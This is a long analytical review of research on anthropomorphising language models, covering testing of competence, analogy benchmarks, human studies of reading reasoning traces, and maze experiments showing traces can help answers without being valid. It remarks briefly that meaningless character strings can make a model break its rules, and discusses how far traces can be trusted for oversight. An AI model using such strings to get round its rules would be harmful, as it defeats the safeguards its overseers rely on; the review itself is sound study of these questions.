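Researchers often describe language models in human terms, and do so more than they used to. In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2026) examined the abstracts of 158,847 computer science papers posted on the preprint site arXiv in 2023 and 2024, all of which mention a "system", "network" or "model".

They adapted a measure called AnthroScore, which hides the word for the system in a sentence and uses RoBERTa, an older language model that fills in gaps, to estimate how likely each pronoun is in its place. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "he" or "she" to the probability of "it", and a sentence counts as anthropomorphic if its score is above zero. For example, if RoBERTa gives "he" and "she" 30% between them and "it" 20%, the score is log 1.5, so the sentence counts. An abstract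 counts as anthropomorphic if it contains at least one such sentence.

By this measure, the share of anthropomorphic abstracts rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024. Among papers on large language models, it rose from just over 40% to 48%. The rise is more certain than the levels, because the axis on the paper's graph of the trend runs only from 12% to 30%, too low to show any of these figures. Ibrahim and Cheng also examined 41,836 computational linguistics abstracts published between 2007 and 2022, and found that the share rose from 5% to 11%. Papers on interpretability, ethics and dialogue had the highest rates, while papers on older topics such as syntax had some of the lowest.

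These counts measure how often researchers write about a system in sentences that would suit a person, not whether they misunderstand the system. The verbs most typical of high-scoring sentences include "understand" and "hallucinate", but also "train" and "prompt". Someone who writes "we prompted the model" is using the normal technical term and need not believe anything false. "Propose" and "outperform" are typical of low-scoring sentences, so some of the growth may be because fewer researchers now propose new models and more of them prompt existing ones. A researcher could also avoid every human word and still assume that a model that passes a bar exam could practise law. To show that the words distort thinking, researchers would have to compare the predictions of people in the field who use them with the predictions of those who don't.

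Ibrahim and Cheng think the words reflect deeper assumptions, and they discuss five. Developers assume that human-like methods, such as reasoning in words, are best for training models. They also assume that a model must reason about human values to be safe. Evaluators assume that tests made for people also measure models. Researchers assume that human-like behaviour requires human judgements or intentions, as when they speak of "deception". Designers assume that using a model should be like talking to a person.

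For each assumption, Ibrahim and Cheng describe work that does without it. For instance, Hao and colleagues built a model that reasons without words by feeding its final list of numbers back in as the next input. Such work shows that alternatives exist and that some perform well, but it is weaker evidence that human frames have held the field back. Ibrahim and Cheng themselves credit these frames with advances such as chain-of-thought prompting. One of their examples also seems wrong. They describe splitting text into words and parts of words as a human-like choice, but developers usually let an algorithm pick the parts based on how often characters occur together, which is not how people learn to read.

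### Two ways to underrate a model

Millière and Rathkopf focus mainly on how researchers test models. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success on a task, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly because of panic despite knowing the subject. Psychologists check for both possibilities in people, but Millière and Rathkopf think that researchers who test language models check almost exclusively for good performance without competence.

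They call one resulting error auxiliary oversight, which means taking every failure as proof that a model lacks the competence being tested. In the mirror test, for example, researchers mark an animal's body where it can see the mark only in a mirror, then watch whether it tries to remove the mark. An animal that does nothing may not recognise itself, or it may recognise itself and not care about the mark.

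The other error is mechanistic chauvinism, which means dismissing a model's solution merely because people solve the problem differently. Millière and Rathkopf judge a method by how general and flexible it is, so they would credit a network with competence at addition if it had learned a general method that no human uses, but not if it had memorised a table.

People are the only undisputed example of thinking with language, and models learn from human data, so one might object that human cognition is the right yardstick. Millière and Rathkopf agree that we have to start there, but they think we should use human abilities only to decide what to look for first, and be ready to revise our categories as we learn how models work. They also warn against definitions that settle the matter in advance. If being implemented in a brain is part of what "reasoning" means, no experiment could show that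 a computer reasons. They therefore want to define abilities at the level of algorithms. That helps only if the definition allows more than one algorithm, since defining addition as carrying tens would still exclude a binary adder.

Looking for auxiliary causes is risky, because someone who wants to excuse a failure can nearly always think of one. Millière and Rathkopf count a difficulty as auxiliary if the cause of the failure lies in parts of the system that don't explain its successes. This is hard to establish from behaviour alone, but researchers can at least remove the supposed difficulty without giving away the answer and see whether the model then succeeds.

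### Asking a model about grammar

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, compared two ways of testing whether a model can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". In the first test, they numbered the sentences, asked the model which was more grammatically correct, and checked whether it gave a higher probability to "1" or "2". In the second, they asked no question and compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two sentences.

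Hu and Frank tested 13 models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights, all trained only to continue text. The models generally did better when they were not asked about grammar. The gap tended to shrink as models got larger, except in the Pythia and OLMo families, which did little better than guess when asked, whatever their size. To answer the question, a model must understand it and compare two numbered options, as well as distinguish the sentences. Many small children likewise speak grammatically long before they can say what is wrong with a sentence.

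A possible objection is that probability isn't the same as grammaticality. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) points out that people recognise some sentences as correct but unlikely and others as incorrect but likely, such as "The keys to the cabinet is on the table". Hu and Frank's pairs reduce this problem because the two sentences in each pair contain almost the same words. But a model could still give a higher probability to "that chair" because "that chairs" is rare in its training text. The comparison shows that the model's predictions follow the grammatical difference, but not whether it applies anything like a rule.

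Hu and Frank needed token probabilities that companies don't provide for closed models, so they could test only open ones. Their results suggest that the testing method matters less for larger models, but they don't show at what size, if any, it stops mattering.

### Giving people and models the same instructions

A nested sentence puts one clause inside another, so a verb may come long after its subject. In "The boxes that the clerk whom the managers trust carries are heavy", "carries" has to agree with "clerk" and "are" with "boxes". In 2022, Lakretz and colleagues tested transformers on such sentences. The models were nearly perfect when the nested part was short but did worse than chance when it was long. People generally did better than the models on the long ones.

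Andrew Lampinen objected in 2023 that this comparison was unfair. As Millière and Rathkopf recount, the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had been given only the sentences. Lampinen therefore put a few worked examples in the prompt. According to *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026), with two examples a small model did at least as well as people, and better on the more complex sentences. A larger model beat people on almost all of them, and both models improved further with eight examples.

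The examples probably didn't teach the models a new ability, because two sentences are very little to learn English agreement from. The people had practised too. Lampinen's result undermines the conclusion that transformers can't handle long nested sentences, but it gives no reason to think that they handle them as people do. Doing better than people may even be a sign that they don't. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* argues that people filter and suppress information because their memory is limited, while models retain more of it.

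*Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) goes further and doubts that the distinction between competence and performance applies to current language models at all. People struggle with "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died", and linguists usually attribute this to limited memory rather than a lack of grammatical knowledge. According to the paper, there is no reason to think that more time or working memory would change how a model handles such sentences.

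Some models do have something like more time to think, since extra computation changes what they can do. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model, built by Geiping and colleagues, that can run part of its network a variable number of times before it produces a token. The model had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who was making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars "but had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". It favoured "jars" after few repetitions and "glow sticks" after more. Reasoning models also often solve harder problems when they can write longer traces. The glow-stick example tests common sense, though, so it doesn't show whether extra computation would help with nested grammar.

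Tests of nested sentences also need to prevent correct guesses. Someone who reads about a dog, a cat and a chase can guess that the dog did the chasing without working out the grammar. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) therefore varies both how deeply the clauses are nested and how plausible the events are. A reader who relies on what dogs usually do will answer wrongly when the cat chases the dog.

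### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

Researchers have argued longest over letter-string analogies. In these problems, a person sees that a b c d changes to a b c e and has to change i j k l in the same way. Most people answer i j k m. In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 outscored the average of 57 students on most types of these problems. They concluded that GPT-3 had acquired an ability to reason by analogy.

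Critics suspected that GPT-3 was drawing on similar puzzles in its training text. *Response* (2023), by Damian Hodel and Jevin West, therefore tested it with a shuffled alphabet printed in the prompt. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this more systematically, moving between two and 20 letters to new positions or replacing the alphabet with a series of symbols. On the simplest problems, people got 75% right overall and did about equally well with each alphabet. GPT-4 got 45% right overall, and its accuracy fell sharply with the unfamiliar alphabets, especially the symbols. On the hardest problems, people got 26% right and GPT-4 got 20%.

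Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the shuffled alphabet tests counting as well as analogy. They argued that a solver has to work out each letter's position in the new alphabet, and that language models are bad at counting items in a list. They tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. It used code to find the letters' positions without being told to, and then did about as well as people.

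That result is weaker than it looks. Webb and colleagues told ordinary GPT-4 to give only the answer, but the version with code usually wrote out long reasoning first, so the improvement may have come partly from the reasoning. They also tested the version with code on only 120 problems, and finding no significant difference from people in a sample of that size doesn't show that the two perform equally well.

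Lewis and Mitchell argue that the problems don't require counting. To replace a letter with its successor, a solver only has to look up which letter comes next. GPT-4 could do this, since it named the next letter in the new alphabets every time they asked. Millière and Rathkopf defend the counting explanation. They argue that a solver must still keep track of how many steps to take, and that this is easier for people because they can look back at the printed alphabet. But a transformer can also draw on earlier parts of the prompt, so this difference may be smaller than they suggest. Counting could plausibly explain failures on problems that involve jumps of two letters. For single steps, it doesn't explain why GPT-4 could name the next letter but often failed to use it.

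Lewis and Mitchell also object that counting positions defeats the purpose of these puzzles, whose inventor, Douglas Hofstadter, designed them to involve no arithmetic. They note that the version with code did less well when it had to sort or repair a sequence, where positions are less useful. Millière and Rathkopf would accept this point as relevant because it concerns how general the method is. It would be mechanistic chauvinism to object only that people don't solve the puzzles by counting.

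A second experiment by Lewis and Mitchell is harder to explain away. They used grids of digits in which the solver has to find the pattern and fill in the blank. The blank is always at the bottom right in the original puzzles. When they moved it elsewhere, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people's went from 72% to 77%. GPT-4 could correctly identify where the blank was, and it still scored 79% when unfamiliar symbols replaced the digits.

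One possible reason is that when the blank is at the end, the answer is the next piece of text, which is what models learn to predict. When the blank is in the middle, the model has to read past the gap and then return to it. If GPT-4 solves the original puzzles by continuing the text, moving the blank removes what its success depends on. The failure would then count against its competence by Millière and Rathkopf's own criterion, even though the change seems trivial to a person and might be called an auxiliary difficulty. Lewis and Mitchell didn't investigate how the model reached its answers, so this is a guess.

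*Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) interprets GPT-4's lower scores with new alphabets as a sign of trouble with retrieval, abstraction and re-representation. These are stages in theories of how people draw analogies, and the scores alone don't show which stage failed, or whether GPT-4 has such stages.

### Newer models

The models in this dispute are now old. Lewis and Mitchell tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and left reasoning models for later work. Newer models have shown similar weaknesses, though the tests don't always give them the best chance to succeed.

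Webb and colleagues were right that abilities that go together in people can occur separately in models. According to *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), even the most advanced models of that time could miscount the characters in a word. Yet OpenAI had reported that its model o1 would place among the top 500 American students in a qualifying exam for the mathematics olympiad. Anyone who judged o1 as we judge students would have expected it to count letters easily.

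*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested whether nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, adapt their reasoning to the problem. It concludes that they respond to how a problem looks rather than to what it requires. But all nine answered without the extended reasoning that many current models can use. Millière and Rathkopf would regard this as a limit on computation, like asking a student to do a long calculation without paper. The result is good evidence about how models answer without extended reasoning, which is how many people use them, but it doesn't show that the same models would fail if they could use it.

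On *ARCANA* (2026), a benchmark for abstraction and analogy, GPT 5.2 scored between about 16% and 20%, while people averaged 58% on one measure and 69% on another. In one comparison, the models had 12 attempts at each problem and people had only one, so the number of attempts didn't disadvantage the models. However, some versions of the task include images, and a model that misreads an image may fail for that reason even if it could work out the analogy. Testers could check this by also giving the model an accurate written description of the image.

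### What behaviour can decide

Behavioural tests can decide between two explanations when the explanations predict different responses to an input we can try. They can also reveal differences that we would overlook if we thought of the system in human terms. In another of Lewis and Mitchell's tests, GPT-4 had to choose which of two stories was more analogous to a third. It was right on all 18 problems when the correct story came first, but on only 13 when it came second. People got 78% right in either order. Describing GPT-4 as "comparing the stories" gives us no reason to expect such a gap, though the size of the gap is uncertain with so few problems.

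Success on many new and varied problems is good evidence that a model has a general ability, but not of which general method it uses. A model that adds correctly could be working in decimal or binary, for example. Mistakes can be more informative, since different methods often fail in different places. Webb and colleagues found that 46% of the errors made by GPT-4 with code followed a valid alternative rule, compared with 39% of people's errors in an earlier study by Lewis and Mitchell. This suggests that the model often found a real pattern even when it missed the expected one. But similar errors don't imply a similar process, because the model ran code to find the positions of the letters and the people didn't.

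Failures are ambiguous for another reason, which Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic interference. Small networks trained on arithmetic can learn a general method and still give wrong answers for a while, because answers they memorised earlier interfere with it. Their mistakes may look the same as those of a network that never learned the method. Researchers can tell such networks apart by examining their internals, but Millière and Rathkopf warn that a pattern found there may contribute little to what the network does. To find out whether GPT-4 failed at counting or at analogy, researchers would have to change the internal states that seem to hold the letters' positions and see whether its answers changed accordingly.

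## Experiments on people reading reasoning traces

A reasoning trace seems to record how the model reached its answer, which behavioural tests can't do. When a calculation in the trace follows an announcement of it, a reader naturally concludes that the announcement led to the calculation. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 examined whether people who read traces this way are right, and how traces affect their judgement of the answer.

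### Guessing which sentences matter

Levy and colleagues tested whether readers can tell which sentences of a trace influence later ones. They treated each sentence as a step and compared the dependencies between steps in the model's process with those in the reader's narrative. Readers can miss real dependencies or see some that don't exist.

The researchers found the real dependencies by deleting steps. Step t depends on an earlier step c if removing c alone changes the meaning of step t when the model writes it again. Another language model rated the similarity of the two versions of step t on a ten-point scale, and the researchers used only clear cases, rated 2 or lower or 8 or higher. Step c could not be the sentence directly before step t, because the model would write that sentence again if it were removed.

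DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, each solved 15 problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems. The researchers turned the resulting 30 traces into 50 questions. Each question showed a trace up to a target step and marked four earlier steps as options. Only one of the four changed the target step when deleted. Participants had to identify it, and as a hint they saw how the changed target step would begin. The 80 participants were native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree, and the better scorers earned a bonus.

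One question is about James, who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The trace restates these numbers, continues with "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" and "First, let's understand the components here", and then mentions the three sprints and the three sessions. The target step is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model begins the target step with "So first, maybe I should find". Many readers would choose the restatement, because it is the only option that mentions 60 metres.

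This is less strange given that the problem itself includes the distance, so the model can still find it there after someone deletes the restatement. The remark about going step by step adds no facts, but it may make the model more likely to list the facts one at a time.

Participants chose the right step 29.0% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Scores ranged from 12% to 48%. People with a technical background did no better than others, and neither did people who spent longer on a question. Accuracy was 37.8% on R1's traces but 20.9% on Qwen's, which is below chance, so Qwen's traces seem to have drawn readers towards the wrong sentences. However, everyone answered the same 50 questions, so the gap may partly reflect which questions happened to come from which model.

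On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same step. That step was right on ten of them, or 40%. The abstract of the August 2025 revision gives 42%, which is impossible with 25 questions. Random guessing would get ten or more of the 25 right about 7% of the time, so even the majority was not clearly better than chance, and agreement among participants was poor evidence that they were right.

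### What the deletion test measures

Levy and colleagues conclude that reasoning models use language "under vastly different rules than humans". Their experiment can't support this, because it included no reasoning written by people. Readers might do just as badly at guessing which sentence, if deleted from a student's working, would make a difference when the student continued from there.

A question about sheep suggests that part of the difficulty lies in the task. Seattle has 20 sheep and Charleston has four times as many, so in the target step the model multiplies 4 by 20. Most readers chose an earlier sentence saying that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle. The correct answer was "Seattle has 20 sheep", a fact that a person would also need for the calculation. These readers seem to have overlooked that the trace repeats the Charleston sentence just before the target step,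 so deleting the earlier copy removes no information.

The deletion test can miss a dependency on anything that appears twice. If a recipe gives the oven temperature twice, crossing out either mention won't change the cake, even though the cook uses the temperature. A reader who thinks the model used the restated 60 metres could therefore be right even though her answer is wrong according to the test.

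Deleting a sentence can also leave text that the model would be unlikely to write. Without "Seattle has 20 sheep", the sheep trace goes from "First, let me note down the information given" to "That's straightforward". The model may continue differently because of this odd gap rather than because it needed the missing fact.

The researchers also had the models always pick the most probable next token, which removes randomness but can exaggerate small effects. Suppose a model gives "Wait" a probability of 41% and "Therefore" 40%. If a deletion lowers the first by one point and raises the second by one, the model draws a conclusion instead of checking its work, although its probabilities have barely changed. Something like this may have happened in a trace about discounted glasses, where deleting the opening "Okay, let's see" changed a sentence 17 steps later from "Wait, is that right?" to "Therefore,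 the total cost should be". The test doesn't measure how strongly the later sentence depended on the opening.

Some of the changes were also minor. In a problem about a dance class, the model originally found a quarter of 16 by dividing by 4. After the deletion, it started to work out 25% of 16 with the decimal 0.25. This was rated as a different step, although both methods give 4.

Finally, the problems were easy. Both models solved all 15 and may have needed little of the text in their traces. Readers could find it easier to recognise the sentences that matter to the answer when the model can't solve the problem without its trace.

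The experiment shows that people who read a trace can't reliably tell which deletion would change a later sentence. That undermines explanations of the form "it wrote this because it had written that", unless someone has tested the connection. The experiment doesn't show that readers misunderstand how the models reached their answers, because the researchers measured effects on later sentences, not on the answers.

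### Measuring importance without deletion

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, avoided several of these problems. They stopped a trace after each step, had the model finish it 50 times from there, and counted how often it reached its original final answer. A step's importance is the change in the probability of that answer when the step is added. The model always continues its own text, and the importance score is graded, so it can reflect small effects.

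In one geometry problem, for example, two steps begin with "Alternatively, maybe" and suggest looking for an error. The first left the probability of the final answer unchanged, while the second raised it from about 52% to about 94%. Someone who described both steps as "the model checks its work" would miss this difference.

Du and colleagues call a step consequential if they can be confident it changes the probability by more than ten percentage points. Such steps were fairly rare in traces from Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights. Nearly every response to the hardest competition problems contained at least one, but a smaller share of responses to GSM8K problems did. This supports the worry that Levy and colleagues chose problems on which the trace often has little effect on the answer.

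Du and colleagues then asked language models to pick out the consequential steps from the text. Capable models beat a simple baseline but stayed far below the best score that the noise in the measurements allows. Training a model for the task helped a great deal on traces that ended in a wrong answer, but much less on those with a right one. People might notice different things than these models did. Still, if a model trained for the task can't recover the information from the text, practice alone probably won't enable human readers to do it.

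Another method blocks the information that flows from an earlier sentence to a later one inside the model and measures how much the later sentence's token probabilities change. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) reports that these changes don't match how the sentences appear to build on one another in the text (their discourse relations). The two were somewhat correlated, but mainly because both depend on how far apart the sentences are. Because this method measures the size of the change, a small effect can't look large just because two words were nearly tied. But blocking information puts the model in an unusual state, much as deleting a sentence does.

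### Traces that readers find clear

The reasoning traces that people find clearest aren't always the ones that help models most. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) further trained four small models on questions about events that overlap in time. They paired correct answers with one of four kinds of text: R1's own traces, summaries of those traces, explanations written afterwards, or short derivations that a program assembled from the relevant facts. R1's traces produced the highest accuracy in three of the four models. The program's derivations helped less than the summaries or the explanations.

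The researchers also asked 100 people, 25 for each kind of text, to rate five examples. R1's traces averaged about 3.4 out of 5 on questions about clarity, while the program's derivations scored between about 4.6 and 4.9. Readers also found R1's traces more tiring and frustrating. One hypothesis in the longer paper on this work, *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), was that the traces that improve accuracy would demand more effort from readers.

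The four kinds of text differed in more than clarity. For example, R1's traces are often long, while the summaries had to stay under 100 words, so the models may have learned more because they had more text. Clarity also doesn't show whether the content is correct, and Bhambri and colleagues cite earlier work in which models improved after training on incorrect traces. Their results are a reason to separate the text that helps a model from the text that people read, but they don't show that a trace must be confusing to be useful.

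Participants rated how far the reasoning helped them understand why the model reached its conclusion. The program's derivations got the highest score, 4.86, although no model had written them. Participants also rated "faithfulness", defined as having no major gaps and fitting the given facts. A reader can check both criteria without knowing anything about how the model reached its conclusion. The participants were rating plausibility, in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms.

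*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) found the same preference. Participants saw R1's answers to hard science and maths questions, some with R1's trace and some with an explanation that argued for the answer. In 83.0% of cases, participants said the explanation helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the trace. But DeepSeek V3, a different model, wrote the explanations after R1 had answered, so they could not be a record of what R1 did. An argument for an answer can therefore make readers feel they understand how a model reached it, even when another model wrote the argument.

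### Finding mistakes in the text

Readers do much better when they only have to check whether the steps are correct. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had GPT-5 solve problems in six formats and planted a single error in some of the solutions. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, participants located 95.5% of the errors and reported an error in 7.7% of the correct solutions. With a format that sets out a plan before carrying it out, they located only 57.1% of the errors and reported an error in 19.2% of the correct solutions.

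The plan format was also the most popular, preferred by 13 of the 50 participants, while 11 preferred ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Lim and colleagues present this as a conflict between what people prefer and what helps them, but the evidence for that conflict comes from few people. Each participant looked for errors only once in each format, so the difference in false alarms is about three people. The difference in locating errors is larger and more convincing.

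Participants in the same study agreed little about which step led most directly to the answer. Their agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.37, depending on the format, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. So people can find a wrong calculation in the text without agreeing on which step mattered most, because they have to infer how each step connects to the answer.

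Missing steps are harder to notice than wrong ones. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues showed each of 800 people one explanation of a moral judgement about a picture and a short text. GPT-4V, a model that handles images, wrote the explanations, and the researchers altered most of them. Participants reported an error in 69.0% of the explanations with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39.4% of those with a missing premise. They also reported an error in 15.5% of the unaltered explanations.

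People leave out obvious steps when they explain things to each other, and listeners fill them in. A reader who does this with a trace may supply a step that the model never took, or may not notice that the model relied on something it didn't write down. The experiment shows that readers overlook gaps in the text, but it doesn't show how often a trace leaves out part of the process, because the researchers themselves removed the premises.

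Confident wording made participants less likely to report an error but had no clear effect on how much they trusted the system. Their trust correlated strongly (0.82) with whether they agreed with its verdict. Flaws in the reasoning also affected trust, at least when they were easy to see. A contradiction lowered average trust from 3.23 to 2.33 on a seven-point scale, so Park and colleagues overstate their finding when they say that users often equate trust with agreement regardless of flaws in the reasoning.

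### Deciding whether to believe an answer

None of these studies asked readers to predict how the model would answer an altered version of the problem, which would directly test whether a trace explains the model. Palod and colleagues tested something of more immediate use, whether a trace helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. They recruited high school graduates, who knew enough to follow the reasoning but usually couldn't solve the problems themselves. Each participant saw eight answers, four of them wrong.

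R1's traces helped people recognise correct answers but made no difference to how often they accepted wrong ones. People who saw only the answers accepted 60.4% of the correct ones and 54.2% of the wrong ones. With R1's traces, people accepted 75.0% of the correct answers and 54.0% of the wrong ones. These results don't support the abstract's claim that traces led people to accept more answers whether or not they were correct.

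The claim fits the one-sided explanations better, since people who read them accepted 74.0% of the correct answers and 58.0% of the wrong ones. But each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so the rise for wrong answers is about four judgements. People accepted the fewest wrong answers (46.9%) when they read explanations that argued both for and against the answer, and they accepted 67.7% of the correct ones.

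People relied heavily on whether a trace made sense to them when judging R1's answers. When they found the trace helpful for understanding how R1 reached its answer, they judged the answer correct 86.7% of the time, although only about half of those answers were correct. When they didn't find it helpful, they judged the answer correct 35.6% of the time, and their judgements were right more often. A confusing trace may have been a useful warning, even if readers couldn't tell what had gone wrong.

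*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) reports a larger experiment on what happens when people have information that the AI lacks. The 752 participants acted as hiring managers. For the first 20 candidates, they saw scores for education and experience. For the next 20, they also saw a score for personality fit, and the researchers told them that the AI didn't have it. Participants made a decision, saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and then decided again. Some also saw a short or long version of the model's reasoning, which the researchers had edited.

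With the extra score available, people who saw no reasoning agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% for those who saw the short version and 81.7% for those who saw the long one. Accuracy improved between the two halves by 18.2 percentage points without reasoning, but by 16.2 points with the short version and 15.0 with the long one. Chen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning led people to make less use of what only they knew.

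The smaller improvement may be partly because the reasoning had already made people slightly more accurate in the first half, when following the AI was a good strategy, which left them less to gain in the second. This doesn't affect the rise in agreement, which comes from comparing people within the second half. There, people followed the AI more often after reading its reasoning, even though they knew it had no information about the candidates' personalities.

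## Experiments that change reasoning traces or the prompts behind them

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, think the mistake is treating traces as reasoning at all. They prefer the neutral term "intermediate tokens" because they think the words "reasoning" and "thinking" give users false confidence and lead researchers into fruitless work, such as measuring a model's effort by the length of its traces. Another explanation is that traces do record how a model reasons, and people may misread them because they read them poorly.

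Researchers often treat chains of thought as a way to interpret a model, a view these papers oppose. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought in a model or dataset also treated them this way. Among papers on autonomous systems, 17 of 27 did.

Kambhampati and colleagues claim nothing guarantees that traces mean what they seem to mean, not that they never do. Models learn from text in which people reason, so they produce text that looks like reasoning, and any match with their internal computation may be a coincidence. The argument doesn't cover explanations that a model writes after its answer, or commands that software agents send to other programs, which those programs must be able to interpret.

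One of their arguments concerns DeepSeek's "aha moment". A person says "aha" because something has just changed in her mind. A model, they argue, has no such internal state, and the forward pass after "aha" differs from the one before it only because the input contains one more token. They are right that nothing carries over between passes except through the text. But the pass that produces "aha" has its own activations, which could reflect an error in the earlier text that was not reflected in any previous pass. The argument doesn't settle whether this happens, so we need experiments.

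### Models trained on maze searches

Because it is hard to tell whether a trace in ordinary language is correct, the same group studied traces that a program can check. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models with about 380 million weights from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a record of how the A* (pronounced "A star") algorithm searched it, and the path that A* found.

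A* keeps an open list of cells it could explore next and a closed list of cells it has finished with. It scores each open cell by adding the number of steps from the start to an estimate of the steps remaining. The estimate here is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. A cell six steps from the start, with the goal three columns and two rows away, scores 11. A* repeatedly moves the open cell with the lowest score to the closed list and adds that cell's free neighbours to the open list. When it moves the goal to the closed list, it retraces its steps to get the path. The trace lists these operations in order, with each cell's coordinates and the two numbers that make up its score.

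A checking program can replay such a trace. It rejects the trace if, for example, an operation enters a wall or closes a cell that isn't on the open list, or if the search leads to a path other than the model's answer.

One model was trained on 500,000 mazes without loops. On new mazes of the same kind, it found a correct path 79.9% of the time, and 97.7% of those answers had a valid trace. Valmeekam and colleagues tested another model, trained on only 50,000 mazes, on harder problems. When the problems were as long as those in its training, its accuracy was 67.8%, and 87.9% of its correct answers had a valid trace. On the longest problems, its accuracy fell to 16.2%, and only 51.8% of its correct answers had a valid trace.

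Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that a valid trace doesn't reliably predict a correct answer, but these percentages measure how often a correct answer has a valid trace. The error counts in their appendix allow a rough estimate of how often a valid trace comes with a correct answer. The model trained on 500,000 mazes wrote 5,000 traces on five kinds of maze, of which 2,130 were valid. About 98% of the valid traces came with a correct answer, compared with about 3% of the invalid ones. Excluding two kinds of maze on which the model found no correct paths raises the second figure to no more than about 10%. Part of the gap arises because the checker rejects traces that disagree with the answer. Even so, whether a trace was valid predicted very well whether this model's answer was correct.

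### Traces from the wrong maze

Valmeekam and colleagues swapped the traces between problems to test whether their content mattered. Each training example contained a maze, its correct path, and a record of A* searching an unrelated maze. Models trained this way learned to write traces in the right format, but the checker rejected every trace.

On familiar mazes, the model trained on swapped traces still found a correct path 83.3% of the time, compared with 79.9% for the model trained on correct traces and 10.0% for a model trained only on mazes and paths, without traces. The advantage of swapped traces was larger when the training mazes had randomly placed walls. On cave-like mazes unlike any in training, the model trained on swapped traces scored 95.4%, compared with 62.1% for the model trained on correct traces. A second pair of models, with different random starting weights, showed the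 same pattern.

So traces can greatly improve a model's answers while containing nothing about the problem. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the model needs consistent traces rather than correct ones. When they mixed correct and swapped traces, accuracy was 64.7% with a quarter of the traces swapped and 60.0% with three quarters swapped. When all the traces were swapped, accuracy returned to at least its original level.

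Nobody has established how the irrelevant text helps. Each extra token gives the network more activations to compute with before it answers, which may help whatever the token is. Kambhampati and colleagues speculate that a trace works as an addition to the prompt. Certain strings of characters that mean nothing to a person can make a model break its rules, and other strings might make a correct answer more likely in the same way.

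The group then used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths. The model trained on loop-free mazes improved from 79.9% to 89.6% on mazes of that kind, and about 98% of its correct answers still had valid traces. The model trained on mazes with random walls improved from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct answers with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The paper's abstract goes too far in saying that validity did not improve at all, since it rose slightly in the first model. But the results show that rewarding correct answers doesn't guarantee better traces.

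The researchers also compared the length of the traces with the number of operations A* needed. For the model trained on loop-free mazes, the rank correlation was 0.98 on mazes of that kind and 0.02 on mazes with random walls. They also gave this model 100 grids with no walls between start and goal, which take A* very little work. It solved five of them and often kept writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens. Someone who sees a trace as human-like thinking, and its length as effort, would wrongly expect these grids to produce the shortest traces.

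### How far the maze results reach

The checker rejects a whole trace if it contains a single illegal operation. Each operation takes about five tokens, so the longest problems required roughly 850 operations. If a model had an independent 99.92% chance of getting each operation right, it would write a flawless trace of that length only about half the time. The fall to 51.8% is therefore consistent with a model that follows A* almost perfectly and still reaches the goal after an error.

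The experiment with swapped traces shows that a model can learn to do without relevant traces, but not that the model with correct traces ignored its own. Similarly, the fact that one program adds by looking up sums in a table doesn't show that another adds without carrying digits. To find out whether the model with correct traces relied on them, researchers would have to change an operation in a trace it had written and see whether its path changed too.

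The models were also small and trained only on mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues therefore ran a partial check on Qwen3 8B, a language model already trained on ordinary text. They trained it further on 50,000 loop-free mazes, with the A* traces written in English sentences. The table shows how often it then found a correct path, as a percentage.

| Further training | Loop-free, as in training | Loop-free, short dead ends | Loop-free, long corridors | Caves | Random walls |
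|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 99.7 | 98.5 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Correct traces and paths | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
| Swapped traces and paths | 98.0 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

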